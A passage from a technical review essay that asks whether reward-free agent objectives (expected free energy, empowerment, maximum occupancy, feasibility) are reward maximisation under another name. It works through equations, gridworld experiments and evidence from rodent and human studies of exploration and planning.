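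Exploration is a better candidate for what active inference adds. Da Costa and colleagues argue that it emerges naturally from expected free energy, whereas reinforcement learning usually depends on random actions or added bonuses. Millidge and colleagues dispute that it follows from the underlying theory. In active inference, perception minimises a related quantity, variational free energy, which is low when beliefs explain the latest observation and stay close to earlier beliefs. Supporters often present expected free energy as the same quantity applied to the future. But when Millidge and colleagues extend variational free energy directly to the future, the new quantity still penalises changes in belief, and they conclude that an agent minimising it would explore as little as possible. To get expected free energy, they have to subtract the expected information gain from this quantity.

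The curiosity therefore comes from how theorists defined the objective, much as it would with an exploration bonus. Millidge and colleagues don't consider this a reason to stop using expected free energy, and they allow that a principled derivation might exist in continuous time. They also propose an alternative, the divergence between the agent's predicted and desired futures, covering both hidden states and observations. It has the same information-seeking term and a clearer justification, but it still needs a desired future, so the objection about reward still applies.

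### All three objectives in one gridworld

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares the three objectives directly. Rubén Moreno-Bote co-originated the maximum occupancy principle, so the comparison is not neutral, although the paper passed peer review for a workshop on active inference.

The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It can hold 30 units of energy, loses one per step, gains 15 from a meal, and dies at zero. A full source has a 20% chance of running out at each step, and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source is full only by standing on it, and elsewhere it relies on its beliefs.

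The variety-seeking agent maximised only the variety of its actions. The active inference agent used sophisticated inference. It preferred all states equally except zero energy, which its designers gave a probability of one in a million. The empowerment agent considered sequences of five actions.

The variety-seeking agent kept travelling between the two food sources, wandering when it had more than about 15 units of energy and heading for food when it had less. The other two agents mostly stayed near one source. This makes sense for the active inference agent, because a food source keeps it alive and is also the only place where it can see the food clearly. The ambiguity term favours a clear view even if the agent learns little from it, so the agent can satisfy this term without ever checking the other corner.

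Active inference also has a setting that controls how strictly the agent chooses the best action. At its strictest, the agent lived for 4,883 steps on average and spent 99.8% of its time on one food source. At its loosest, it explored most of the grid but lived for only 539 steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also picked a setting at which its lifespan and the randomness of its policy were similar to those of the variety-seeking agent:

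| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

This is the most informative part of the comparison because it shows that the variety-seeking agent used its randomness to cover more ground, and did not simply act more randomly or take more risks with its life. But covering ground is close to what that agent maximises, and the strict active inference agent lived far longer than its looser versions. Which agent did better depends on whether one values variety or survival.

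The result for empowerment is weaker. The food sources are eight moves apart, so an agent at one source that looks five steps ahead can't see the other. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote considered that looking ten steps ahead would take too much computation, and they didn't test empowerment over options or learned skills, which would let an agent look further ahead.

In a second version of the world, food was supposed to run out when the agent visited it. However, in the published settings, a full source has the same 20% chance of running out whether or not the agent is there, so unless they contain a misprint, the second version is the same as the first.

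The other setting is the active inference agent's penalty for dying. A preference of one in a million for zero energy implies a penalty of about 1,382, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100, which makes death a little over a third as desirable as any other state. With a penalty of 1,382, the agent lived much longer but hardly explored. With a penalty of 0, it could come to prefer starving to being well fed. Using 100 made active inference look more like the maximum occupancy principle, so that choice probably didn't create the difference between them. But the agent's behaviour depends strongly on this number, which its designers supplied.

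Mylonas and Moreno-Bote report Alex Kiefer's argument that both theories maximise entropy under a constraint that keeps the agent alive, with the constraint explicit in active inference and implicit in the maximum occupancy principle. In this gridworld, designers wrote both constraints. They gave the active inference agent a low preference for zero energy and left the maximum occupancy agent only one action once its energy reached zero.

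## Are these objectives reward under another name?

A designer can convert an active inference agent's preferences into rewards with one line of algebra. If feasibility, empowerment and varied futures convert as easily, then "reward-free" describes how researchers talk about these agents more than how the agents work. A reward function that reproduces an agent's behavior is, by itself, weak evidence that the agent's objective is reward under another name, because anyone can construct such a function after seeing what the agent did. The evidence is stronger if a designer could have written the function without knowing how the agent should behave, and if it would still match the agent's behavior after the environment changed.

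### Feasibility is an expected reward

Ringstrom and Schrater compute feasibility, which they call κ, from a goal function g and a constraint function c:

κ(s) = maxₐ [ g(s, a) c(s, a) + (1 − g(s, a)) c(s, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) κ(s′) ]

The product g·c is the chance that the agent completes the goal now without breaking a constraint. The product (1 − g)·c is the chance that it neither completes the goal nor breaks a constraint. The ordinary Bellman equation has a reward in place of g·c and a discount rate γ in place of (1 − g)·c, but the two equations are otherwise the same.

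Suppose that the agent in the errand stands at the locked door with the key and plenty of water. The lock turns on 80% of attempts, and each attempt has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, which would break a constraint. The "reward" for an attempt is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, the "discount" is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the remaining 0.05 is the chance of failure. If the agent can keep trying, then

κ = 0.76 + 0.19κ, so κ = 0.76 / 0.81 ≈ 0.94.

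A designer would get the same number by giving the agent a reward of 1 for opening the door quietly and 0 for anything else, and ending the task when the door opens or the alarm sounds. The expected total reward is then the probability of success. The designer can write this reward without knowing the best policy or the transition probabilities, and the same reward works in any building. By either standard, maximising feasibility is maximising a reward.

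The discount in this equation is the chance that the task is still open, not a measure of impatience. Replacing it with a fixed γ gives a different quantity. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, warn that at practical discount rates the discounted total can be far from the true probability of success. They study goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "fetch the key, then open the door", and turn each goal into the problem of reaching a target state.

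Removing the fixed discount allows wrong values to satisfy the equation. In one of their examples, the agent can either wait, which changes nothing, or make a single attempt that succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in permanent failure, so its best chance of success is 0.5. But the equation only requires the value of waiting to equal the larger of the value of waiting and the value of trying, so 0.5, 0.8 and 1 all satisfy it. A learning agent that started with a guess of 0.8 would find nothing to correct and might wait forever. Ringstrom and Schrater's equation has the same problem wherever the agent can wait safely, because (1 − g)·c is then 1. A planner avoids it by starting every value at 0 and working upwards.

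An agent that learns from samples needs another method. Xuan and Wang first have it learn discounted values, which are 0 exactly where the current policy can never reach the target. The agent fixes the values there at 0, so that the undiscounted equation has only one solution, and then improves the policy. Xuan and Wang prove that, under standard conditions, this method finds a policy with the highest probability of success. They call it reinforcement learning, although the only number anyone supplies is a value of 1 at the target.

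### Breaking ties

Even with the right values, waiting and trying tie at 0.5, because the agent can still make its attempt later. Ringstrom and Schrater's planner breaks such ties by minimising the expected time to success. A designer can imitate this rule with a reward too. In the errand, the agent starts with six steps' worth of water, so the amount left shows how much time has passed. The designer could give a reward of 1 for opening the door, plus a small bonus for each unit of water left.

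Suppose several plans open the door 80% of the time and no other plan does better than 78%. With a bonus of 0.003 per unit, the water adds at most 0.018. That is too little to close the 0.02 gap, but enough to decide between the plans that tie at 80%. Any problem with a deadline and a finite number of plans has a smallest such gap, so some bonus is always small enough to act only as a tiebreaker.

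However, the designer has to know how small the bonus must be. In another building, a faster plan might work 79% of the time, and the same bonus could lead the agent to choose it. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove that when an agent gives one discounted reward strict priority over another, no single reward reproduces its whole ranking of policies, apart from degenerate cases, even if that reward picks out the right best policy. The reason applies to feasibility as well. Policies that act partly at random can have chances of success as close together as one likes, so any fixed bonus is too large for some pair. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

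Strict priority isn't always desirable, though. An agent that puts the chance of success first will take a very long detour to raise it from 99.9% to 99.91%. Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that their method encourages "overly cautious policies" and say that calibrating risk better remains to be done. With a reward, the designer could choose how much time to trade for safety by setting the size of the bonus.

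### What the value leaves out

The conversion from feasibility to reward covers what the planner maximises, but not everything it stores. Suppose the agent has two options for fetching the key. Each succeeds 70% of the time, one after two steps and the other after five, so both have a feasibility of 0.7 if we ignore the water. If the door is another three steps from the key and the water lasts six steps, a plan that starts with the quick option still has a 70% chance of success, but one that starts with the slow option has none. The option kernels store both arrival times, so the planner can rule out the slow option before the agent sets off.

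Ringstrom and Schrater say that nobody knows how to solve large problems of this kind by valuing each option separately and adding up the values. They allow one exception, when nothing is random and every step costs the same. The total cost of reaching the goal then gives the arrival time. For example, a total cost of 12 at 2 per step means six steps, and an infinite cost means that the agent can't reach the goal. In general, one can compute an option's value from its kernel by summing each outcome's probability times its discounted reward, but one can't recover the kernel from the value alone.

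Yet each entry in a kernel is an expected reward. The probability of finishing at the key on the second step is the expected total of a reward that is 1 for finishing there at that moment and 0 for anything else. A kernel with 100 possible end points and 50 possible finishing times therefore amounts to 5,000 value functions for the same policy. Ringstrom and Schrater's case is strongest as an argument for storing much more than one value per state. That argument doesn't require agents to give up reward, and both researchers accept that reward maximisation could in principle lead an agent to develop similar structures.

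### Adding up empowerment gains

Ringstrom and Schrater's agent ranks plans by empowerment gain. As long as its world model and options stay the same, the gain from a whole plan is the sum of the gains at each step:

Emp(s_T) − Emp(s₀) = [Emp(s₁) − Emp(s₀)] + [Emp(s₂) − Emp(s₁)] + … + [Emp(s_T) − Emp(s_T₋₁)]

When the gains are added, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final value minus the initial one. If an agent's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.5 as it gets thirsty, returns to 2 when it drinks, and rises to 3 when it picks up the key, the gains are −0.5, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1 bit. An agent that received these gains as rewards would rank plans in the same order.

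This works for a plan that ends. Over an endless life with discounting, the result depends on a small detail. Reinforcement learning researchers often give agents hints through potential-based shaping, which adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where Φ can be any score for states. Skalse and Abate list it among the changes to a reward that don't affect how it ranks policies. If Φ is empowerment, the discounted total is

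Σ γᵗ [ γ Emp(sₜ₊₁) − Emp(sₜ) ] = −Emp(s₀),

whatever the agent does. For instance, take γ = 0.9 and an agent with 2 bits. If it picks up the key and has 3 bits from then on, it earns 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 on the first step and 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 on every later one, for a total of −2. If it dies at once, it earns 0 − 2 = −2 and then nothing. An agent with only this reward would have no reason to prefer the key to death.

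Leaving out the extra γ changes the answer:

Σ γᵗ [ Emp(sₜ₊₁) − Emp(sₜ) ] = −Emp(s₀) + (1 − γ) [ Emp(s₁) + γ Emp(s₂) + γ² Emp(s₃) + … ]

The agent now receives a total of 1 for the key and −2 for death. Since the starting state is given, this agent ranks policies by the discounted sum of its future empowerment. Ji and colleagues gave their agents the same objective. They define the environment as a decision process "without a reward function" and then train a policy with empowerment "as a reward". Both descriptions are accurate because the environment supplies no reward and the agent generates its own.

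The two objectives can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent can stay where it has 3 bits of empowerment, or enter a one-way tunnel where it has 0 bits for 20 steps before reaching a place with 4 bits. If its plans are long enough to include the far end, an agent that compares empowerment at the end of a plan with that at the start enters the tunnel and gains 1 bit. An agent that adds up discounted empowerment, with γ at 0.9, gets a total of 30 by staying and about 4.9 by going, so it stays. Ringstrom and Schrater's objective is closer to a single reward at the end of each plan, and how far ahead the agent plans determines which rewards it can consider.

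### Received and computed quantities

Ringstrom and Schrater reply that the agent derives both feasibility and empowerment gain from its own world model rather than receiving them. Sutton's reward hypothesis is about a signal that the agent receives, and an agent that gets reward through an input has to predict it like any other input. A comment on the forum post *AGI will have learnt utility functions* describes AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, as predicting its future rewards along with everything else it will sense. The commenter concludes, while admitting to possible confusion, that AIXI has no utility function. Such an agent needs evidence from past rewards before it can value a key, whereas an agent that computes empowerment can value the key as soon as its model includes a door that the key opens and a way through it.

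But many agents that maximise reward also compute it. In the second phase of Jin and colleagues' reward-free exploration, the agent receives a complete reward function and can use it to evaluate plans it has never tried. The definition of a decision process does not specify whether the reward comes from a sensor or from the agent's own program.

Ringstrom and Schrater gain an explanation by computing the quantity. They define an agent as a system that can interpret what something does for it, given its own structure, and act on that as a reason. An agent that calculates empowerment can trace the key's value to the places the key lets it reach, whereas an agent with a stored table of rewards has only the fact that the key is worth 1. The explanation still stops at empowerment itself, which the designer chose.

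Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues draw a more precise distinction. They call a reward intrinsic if it depends on the agent's policy or on the transition probabilities, so that it can change as the agent learns, and extrinsic if it depends on neither. By this definition, a goal function supplied by a designer is an extrinsic reward, while empowerment is intrinsic. Ringstrom and Schrater's larger problems fall somewhere in between. Their planner derives a separate goal from the world model for each action that would change another part of the world, such as drinking at the lake or picking up the key. But the overall task of bringing honey and flowers to a friend still comes from outside.

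Learning also makes it harder to convert empowerment gain into a sum of rewards. Suppose an agent has the key and 2 bits of empowerment, but no option for going through the door. If it then learns one without moving, its empowerment rises to 3 bits, and no reward for moving between places accounts for the extra bit. A critic can repair the sum by treating the agent's knowledge as part of its state, but a table of rewards would then need an entry for every possible state of knowledge. In practice, the designer would have to write down the empowerment calculation itself.

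This helps Ringstrom and Schrater less with any single decision. Their formula uses the agent's current model at both the start and the end of a plan, so the agent doesn't count what it might learn along the way. When it chooses, it ranks plans by a fixed function of where they end.

### Tasks about what is possible

A stronger reply concerns what happens when the agent moves to a different environment. Skalse and Abate examine instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent never has to go back, but it must keep the ability to do so. They call such tasks modal, a philosopher's term for facts about what could or must happen. A modal reward function takes the transition probabilities as an extra input, written here as P:

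r(s, a, P)

For example, it could pay 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't return.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in any one environment, an ordinary reward can rank policies exactly as a modal reward does. The designer can construct it by computing the modal reward for every state and action and recording the results. However, no single ordinary reward matches a modal reward across all environments unless the modal reward is "vacuous", which they define as being matched by some ordinary reward in every environment. This half of the theorem is therefore true by definition, and it matters only because there are tasks that aren't vacuous, which are easy to find.

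Two buildings each have a cellar, but only one cellar has a ladder. An agent that goes down and never uses the ladder passes through the same states and takes the same actions in both buildings, and so does an agent that stays upstairs. Any ordinary reward therefore gives each policy the same total in both buildings. But the instruction to keep a way back makes the two policies equally good in the building with the ladder and makes going down worse in the other, so no fixed reward can match it.

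Empowerment works the same way. The agent in the cellar has more empowerment if there is a ladder, whether or not it ever climbs it. An engineer could compute empowerment everywhere in each building and store the values as an ordinary reward, but no single table would be correct for both buildings. Feasibility is different, because a reward of 1 for opening the door is correct wherever the door is, and only the size of the tie-breaking bonus has to change. This is the clearest difference between the two objectives, and it makes empowerment harder to dismiss as an ordinary reward.

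Skalse and Abate argue that matching a modal task with an ordinary reward takes too much work, since the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return. That requires detailed knowledge of an environment that the agent is supposed to explore for itself. They also think modal tasks could be useful when an agent trains in an imperfect simulation. Telling the agent to avoid states from which it could quickly get into danger may protect it better than telling it to avoid only the dangerous states. They still think reinforcement learning can handle such tasks, and they cite existing algorithms for some of them and sketch a more general approach. An agent can therefore pursue a modal task by maximising a number, provided that the number changes with the environment.

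### When the reward depends on the policy

The maximum occupancy principle differs more from ordinary reward, because it scores each action by how unlikely it was under the agent's own policy. With two identical buttons, an agent scores 1 bit on average by pressing each half the time and 0 by always pressing the same one. If each button had a fixed reward, pressing them equally often would yield the average of the two rewards, which can't exceed the larger one. So even in a single environment, no ordinary reward for states and actions ranks policies the same way.

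Part of the objective is nevertheless an ordinary reward. If |A(s)| is the number of actions available in a state and u is the policy that picks them all equally often, then

H(A | s) = log₂ |A(s)| − D(π ‖ u).

The first term depends only on the state. The second is a penalty for departing from random choice, and depends on the policy. In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' four-room simulation, a living agent away from the walls has nine actions and a dead one has no choice, so the first term adds about 3.17 bits for each step the agent is alive and away from the walls. The agent therefore behaves as if it were rewarded for surviving and penalized for being predictable.

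Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that an agent with only the second term has no preference for states with more actions. It would also have no reason to eat, since it could avoid the penalty entirely by acting at random until it starved. In this simulation, then, the variety-seeking agent stays alive because of the part of its objective that a designer could have written as an ordinary reward.

### Rejecting reward and rejecting utility

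In the forum exchange about Ringstrom's 2022 paper, a commenter objected that giving up reward doesn't mean giving up utility, and the poster answered that agents that seek empowerment or minimise free energy can't be maximising utility. The post *Utility versus Reward function* proves that, for an agent that acts a limited number of times, every reward function has a matching utility function and vice versa, so that agents maximising either would choose the same policies. Many reward functions match the same utility function, because a designer can add some reward at one step and subtract the same amount at a later one. The post treats agents that might act forever as a separate case.

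Ringstrom's example of a video game that caps money at 999 fits this result. If the reward is the change in the player's balance at each step, the total reward is the final balance minus the starting balance, with or without a cap. Coins above the cap don't change the balance, so they add no reward.

The poster was wrong about empowerment. For a fixed model, an agent that picks the plan whose final state has the highest expected empowerment is maximising expected utility, even though it receives no reward.

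The poster had a better case about active inference, but for a different reason. An active inference agent that prefers the door to be open with probability 0.9 will choose a plan that opens it 90% of the time over both a plan that always opens it and one that never does. The expected utility of a gamble always lies between the utilities of its best and worst outcomes, so no utility function over outcomes can produce this choice. The maximum occupancy agent violates the same rule when it prefers a random choice of button to either button. Both agents value the probabilities themselves as well as the outcomes. They depart from expected utility, but each still ranks its policies by a single number.

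### Which meaning of "reward-free" applies

The objectives differ in which of the four meanings of "reward-free" fit them:

| Objective | Learns without outside reward | No reward in the planner | Aims come from something else | Maximises no scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Untested, since designers supplied the world model | In name only, though it stores more than values | Only for goals taken from the world model | No |
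| Empowerment gain | Untested, for the same reason | In name only, for a fixed model | Yes | No |
| Discounted empowerment (Ji and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, once designers choose the variables | No |
| Maximum occupancy | Yes | No, but the reward depends on the policy | Yes, once designers define the actions | No |
| Expected free energy | Untested in the gridworld comparison | Partly, since preferences act as reward | No, designers write the preferences | No |

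The entries for empowerment gain depend on the agent continuing to calculate its empowerment. An engineer could compute an agent's empowerment in every state of one building, store the results, and give them to a second agent as rewards at the end of each plan. If both agents knew the building equally well and planned equally far ahead, they would choose the same plans. Their plans would begin to differ when someone removed a ladder from the cellar, or when the first agent learned to open another door, because the first agent would recalculate its empowerment while the second still used the stored values.

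## What animals and people do

An engineer can read an agent's program to see whether it calculates its empowerment or looks up a stored reward. But psychologists and neuroscientists have to use a rat's behaviour and recordings of its brain cells to infer how it chooses. The most useful experiments introduce a reward or rearrange the environment, then measure how much the animal has to relearn.

### Learning a maze without food

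In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze, one trial per day. All the rats were hungry, according to Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, and another never did. The third found none until day 11, then found it every day.

According to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, the always-fed rats made steadily fewer errors over the 17 days, while the never-fed rats improved only a little. The late-fed rats improved dramatically on day 12, after a single meal in the maze. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* adds that they did as well as the always-fed rats that day and continued to do so afterwards.

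If rats learned only from food, one meal would not be enough to explain this. Under the simplest learning rule, value spreads back from the food one step per trial, so the meal would have taught the rats only about their last turn. A faster rule would credit every turn on the way to the food, including the wrong ones. To avoid the wrong turns the next day, the rats must already have known something about where the passages led. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the knowledge doesn't show until the animal has a use for it.

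The experiment doesn't prove that the rats learned without any reward. The never-fed rats improved slightly, so something other than food affected them. They may have wanted to get out of the maze, or exploring may have been rewarding in itself. The experiment also doesn't show how the late-fed rats chose their route once they knew about the food. They could have added a reward to an existing world model, as in Jin and colleagues' two phases, or treated the food as a goal and worked out how to reach it. Latent learning therefore counts against the idea that animals learn only from outside reward, but it fits both a planner that uses reward and one that doesn't.

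### Laps and loops of goals

To join plans, an agent has to keep track of what it has done as well as where it is. In the errand, for example, it has to track whether it holds the key. Ringstrom and Schrater represent this kind of information separately from the map, so that the agent can carry it over to a different building. They cite the discovery of "lap cells" as a sign that brains do something similar.

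Sun and colleagues found these cells in 2020 by recording from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes the experiment. Mice ran four laps of a square track for each helping of food, always in the same corner, and repeated this 15 to 20 times. Of the cells recorded, 72% were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In 31% of those, the firing rate also depended on the lap. A cell might fire strongly at its spot on the second lap and weakly on the others.

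When the mice moved to a circular track, the cells' preferred spots changed, but 38% of the strongly lap-tuned cells still preferred the same lap. The brain therefore stores the count at least partly separately from the location. But a reward-maximising agent would also need the count to know when food was due, as the agent in Abel and colleagues' two rooms needed to remember its last button press.

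El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, studied longer sequences. They trained 13 mice in a maze with nine locations in a three-by-three grid. Four of the locations gave water, but only in a fixed order, a, b, c, d, which then repeated. Each new task kept this loop but changed the four locations. Nine of the mice completed all 40 tasks.

When a mouse first reached d on the first trial of a new task, it had never travelled from d to a in that task, so it could know that a came next only if it had learned the pattern from earlier tasks. On late tasks, the mice took the shortest route from d to a more often than chance, and more often than they returned to a too early from b or c. On early tasks, they did not.

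El-Gaby and colleagues also recorded from the medial frontal cortex of seven mice during tasks 21 to 40. They found that 74% of the neurons responded to how far the mouse had got towards its next reward. The activity of these neurons stretched or compressed to fit the duration of the journey. A neuron that fired two-thirds of the way to the reward would fire six seconds into a nine-second journey and ten seconds into a fifteen-second one.

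El-Gaby and colleagues propose that the mice kept track of the whole loop using many rings of neurons in the cortex. Each ring starts with a particular step, such as reaching water at location 1. Activity moves around the ring as the mouse collects further rewards, and returns to the beginning when the mouse is due back at that step. With many rings active at once, the cortex would hold the entire route.

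The recordings give the ring model some support. El-Gaby and colleagues used some tasks to estimate how long after a given step each neuron fired, then tested the estimates on a task they had left out. The timing matched for 39% of the neurons tuned to a stage of the loop, compared with 25% expected by chance. Activity at the right moment also helped to predict whether a mouse would later return to a step, even after the researchers accounted for its choices on the previous ten trials. They didn't switch the neurons on or off, so they can't say whether this activity causes the choice.

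This looks only partly like the planner that Ringstrom and Schrater describe. The mice reused the structure of a task in new places, which a table of rewards for one maze can't explain. But an option kernel records when an option will end, while these neurons respond to the fraction of the journey completed, whatever its length. Other parts of the brain might track the time. The closest test of composition would be whether an animal can build a new sequence out of pieces of two old ones, such as ABHI from ABCD and FGHI, but El-Gaby and colleagues say their findings don't address this.

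### Building a map by replay

*Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (Bakermans, Warren and colleagues, 2025) considers a different kind of joining, in which the animal assembles a new map from familiar parts. Some brain cells fire when the animal is at a certain distance and direction from a wall, an object or a reward, in any room. In the model, the hippocampus ties these cells to locations. A memory of a location might include that the reward is three steps north and a wall is one step east, which already implies what to do there.

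The researchers first tested the idea in simulation. They trained one neural network to choose actions from its absolute position and another to choose from its distance and direction to walls and rewards. Both did well in the room where they had trained. In a new room, the first failed, while the second still found good routes around several walls. The researchers supplied the best action for every training example, so the network had help in learning. But it doesn't add up rewards when it acts. A reward is a place it heads for, more like a goal function than the r in a decision process.

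The model also reproduces latent learning. A simulated agent explored a room with a wall in it and later found a reward. If it had already stored the wall's position, it needed only one more visit to a place behind the wall to know the best action there. An agent that started mapping the room only after finding the reward had to rediscover the wall.

Visiting every place again would be slow, so Bakermans and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus revisits them through replay. When an animal rests, its place cells often fire in rapid sequences that trace paths through the maze. One established interpretation is that the brain is performing Bellman updates, which depend heavily on the order of replay because value has to travel backwards from the reward. The order doesn't matter if replay instead records directions to the reward. An animal that imagines walking to a place three steps south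 of the reward knows that the reward is three steps north, whatever route it took. In the simulations, if the imagined steps were accurate, one visit to each place was enough even along random paths, while Bellman updates needed many more.

Bakermans and colleagues then looked for signs of map-building in existing recordings. In one dataset, rats alternated between a "home" well, which stayed in place for the day, and other wells that changed at random. After a replay at the home well, a cell tended to fire more at the exact location where it had fired in the replay. Replays elsewhere didn't have this effect. When the home well moved the next day, some cells' firing locations appeared to move with it, keeping the same distance and direction from it. In a second dataset, some doors in a four-room maze locked without warning. Cells that fired outside their usual locations while the animal sat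 at a locked door were more likely to acquire new preferred locations. The researchers couldn't detect replay directly in this dataset and call the result suggestive.

The recordings fit the prediction, which Bakermans and colleagues had published before testing it, but they don't show that replay causes the change. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* (Pfeiffer, 2018) lists other possibilities, including that replay merely reflects existing connections between cells. In that case, a new connection could produce both the replay and the later change in firing. There is some evidence of similar processes in people. *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit* reports that when people work out how parts fit together, they use the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex in ways that resemble planning. The task was to understand a present arrangement,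 so the same circuits may serve problems that don't involve travelling to a reward.

### Do people look for control?

Most of the direct evidence on whether animals value control for its own sake comes from people. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed the choices of more than 29,000 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, who begin with four elements, such as water and fire, and combine them to make new objects. Two motives helped to explain players' choices, making a successful combination now and making objects that would be useful in further combinations. The second motive disappeared in a version without meaningful names for the objects, which suggests that players had been relying on everyday knowledge to guess what would be useful.

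These results rule out a player who cares only about the next success, but not one who wants to discover as many objects as possible by the end of the game. That player would also prefer useful objects, because they lead to more discoveries later, and an ordinary value function would reflect this.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, used Crafter, the survival game on which Ji and colleagues based their empowerment test. They analysed the play of 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults, who played for up to 20 minutes without a score or stated aim. The study compared three possible objectives: the variety of states visited (entropy), the amount learned from new experiences (information gain) and empowerment. Players who unlocked more achievements had higher entropy and empowerment, but not reliably higher information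 gain. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising.

The study measured empowerment and information gain differently, which makes the comparison uneven. It summed empowerment over all the situations a player had experienced and treated untried actions as having random results, so the total tends to grow as someone plays and makes more things. It averaged information gain per action, and that average tends to fall as the game becomes familiar. Success could therefore have caused the high empowerment score, rather than resulted from empowerment.

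In the same study, Lidayan and colleagues trained one AI agent on a reward for achievements and health. It had higher empowerment than the children on average, although control was not part of its reward. High empowerment is therefore poor evidence that a player was seeking it. The children's own words may be better evidence of how they played. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal, such as needing to mine something, unlocked more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.8). The sample is tiny, and the researchers present this result as preliminary.

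An experiment can separate control from variety more cleanly than a game. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, showed 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. In one machine, the large, medium and small slots each reliably produced a star of the matching size. Another produced the same size from every slot, and the third produced sizes at random. If a participant can choose among three slots, the matching machine provides log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment and the other two provide none.

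When asked to make an extra-small star with a new slot, 81% of the adults and 46% of the children chose the right slot on the matching machine, where Yiu and colleagues put chance at one in three. A second study used machines that controlled either size or brightness and varied the other at random, and most people picked the machine that controlled the property they needed. These results show that people can recognise control and use it, but they are little evidence that people value it for itself, since anyone who wants a small star, for whatever reason, should use a machine that can make one on demand.

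When asked which machine they would keep for work, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the matching machine. For play, 59% of adults still chose it, but the children divided almost evenly among all three machines. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work.

Empowerment predicts the adults' favourite, but not the children's even split or the move towards randomness. The maximum occupancy principle does no better, because all three machines are equal if it counts only the variety of actions, and people should prefer the random one if it also counts unpredictable results. People may want different things from work and play, or some of the children may not have understood the machines.

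Infants can't follow instructions, so their behaviour is harder to explain by a task that someone has set them. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, so that kicking moved it. Three-month-olds learned to kick. In related studies, babies kept up a movement that worked even when they only glanced at the result, and they smiled when they caused the effect but not when it happened independently. So the sight of a moving mobile can't be the whole reward. The babies also alternated between kicking and keeping still, so the mobile moved less. Yiu and colleagues interpret this as a search for empowerment. Alternating would also be a good way to find out whether kicking works, so information gain explains it about as well.

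### What a defender of reward can say

A defender of reward can accept most of this and say that control is one of the things that babies find rewarding. To support the claim that brains contain a reward signal in the first place, the usual evidence is dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from monkeys with the error that a reinforcement learning agent uses to correct its value function:

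δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If a drop of juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, an unexpected drop produces an error of 1. Once a light reliably predicts the juice, the error occurs at the light instead, and the error at the juice is 1 − 1 = 0. If the light comes on and no juice follows, the error is −1. The dopamine neurons followed much the same pattern, firing at unexpected juice, then at the light instead, and pausing when the juice failed to arrive.

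This is strong evidence that brains learn to predict reward, and a theory of animals that left this out would be incomplete. It is weaker evidence that a sum of rewards determines every choice. An animal could learn values for familiar situations and plan towards goals in unfamiliar ones, and the late-fed rats seem to have used more than stored values.

Evolution could explain where the signal comes from. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants. A squirrel can't count its descendants, but it can feel hunger and pain, so selection could have shaped those feelings into a reward, much as a designer would. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched for the reward functions that led simulated agents to eat the most over their lives. In one environment, boxes contained food only in the second half of an agent's life. The best reward functions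 rewarded opening boxes from the start, so the agent was already skilled at it when the food appeared. Evolution could therefore make control rewarding even when it brings no immediate benefit. But selection acts on what animals do, so it could equally have produced a brain that calculates its options without a reward signal.

The body gives the defender of reward a more specific argument. Homeostasis is the process that keeps conditions such as temperature and hydration close to the levels an animal needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define a drive D, which measures how far the body is from those levels, and set the reward equal to the reduction in drive:

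rₜ = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

Here h is the state of the body. If the ideal water level is 10 and an animal at 4 drinks until it reaches 7, the drive falls from 6 to 3 and the reward is 3. If the animal starts at 9 and drinks until it reaches 12, the drive rises from 1 to 2, so drinking the same amount gives a reward of −1. The discounted sum of these rewards works as it did for empowerment gains, so an animal that maximises it keeps its body close to the ideal levels for as long as it can.

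In this account, as in Ringstrom and Schrater's, the value of water depends on the animal's condition, which explains why a thirsty mouse works for water and a full one may not. This difference rules out a fixed reward for each drink, but neither theory assumes one. El-Gaby and colleagues relied on thirst to motivate their mice, restricting their water and keeping them at 88–92% of their normal weight. They avoided making the mice thirstier because too much motivation is known to make animals worse at planning.

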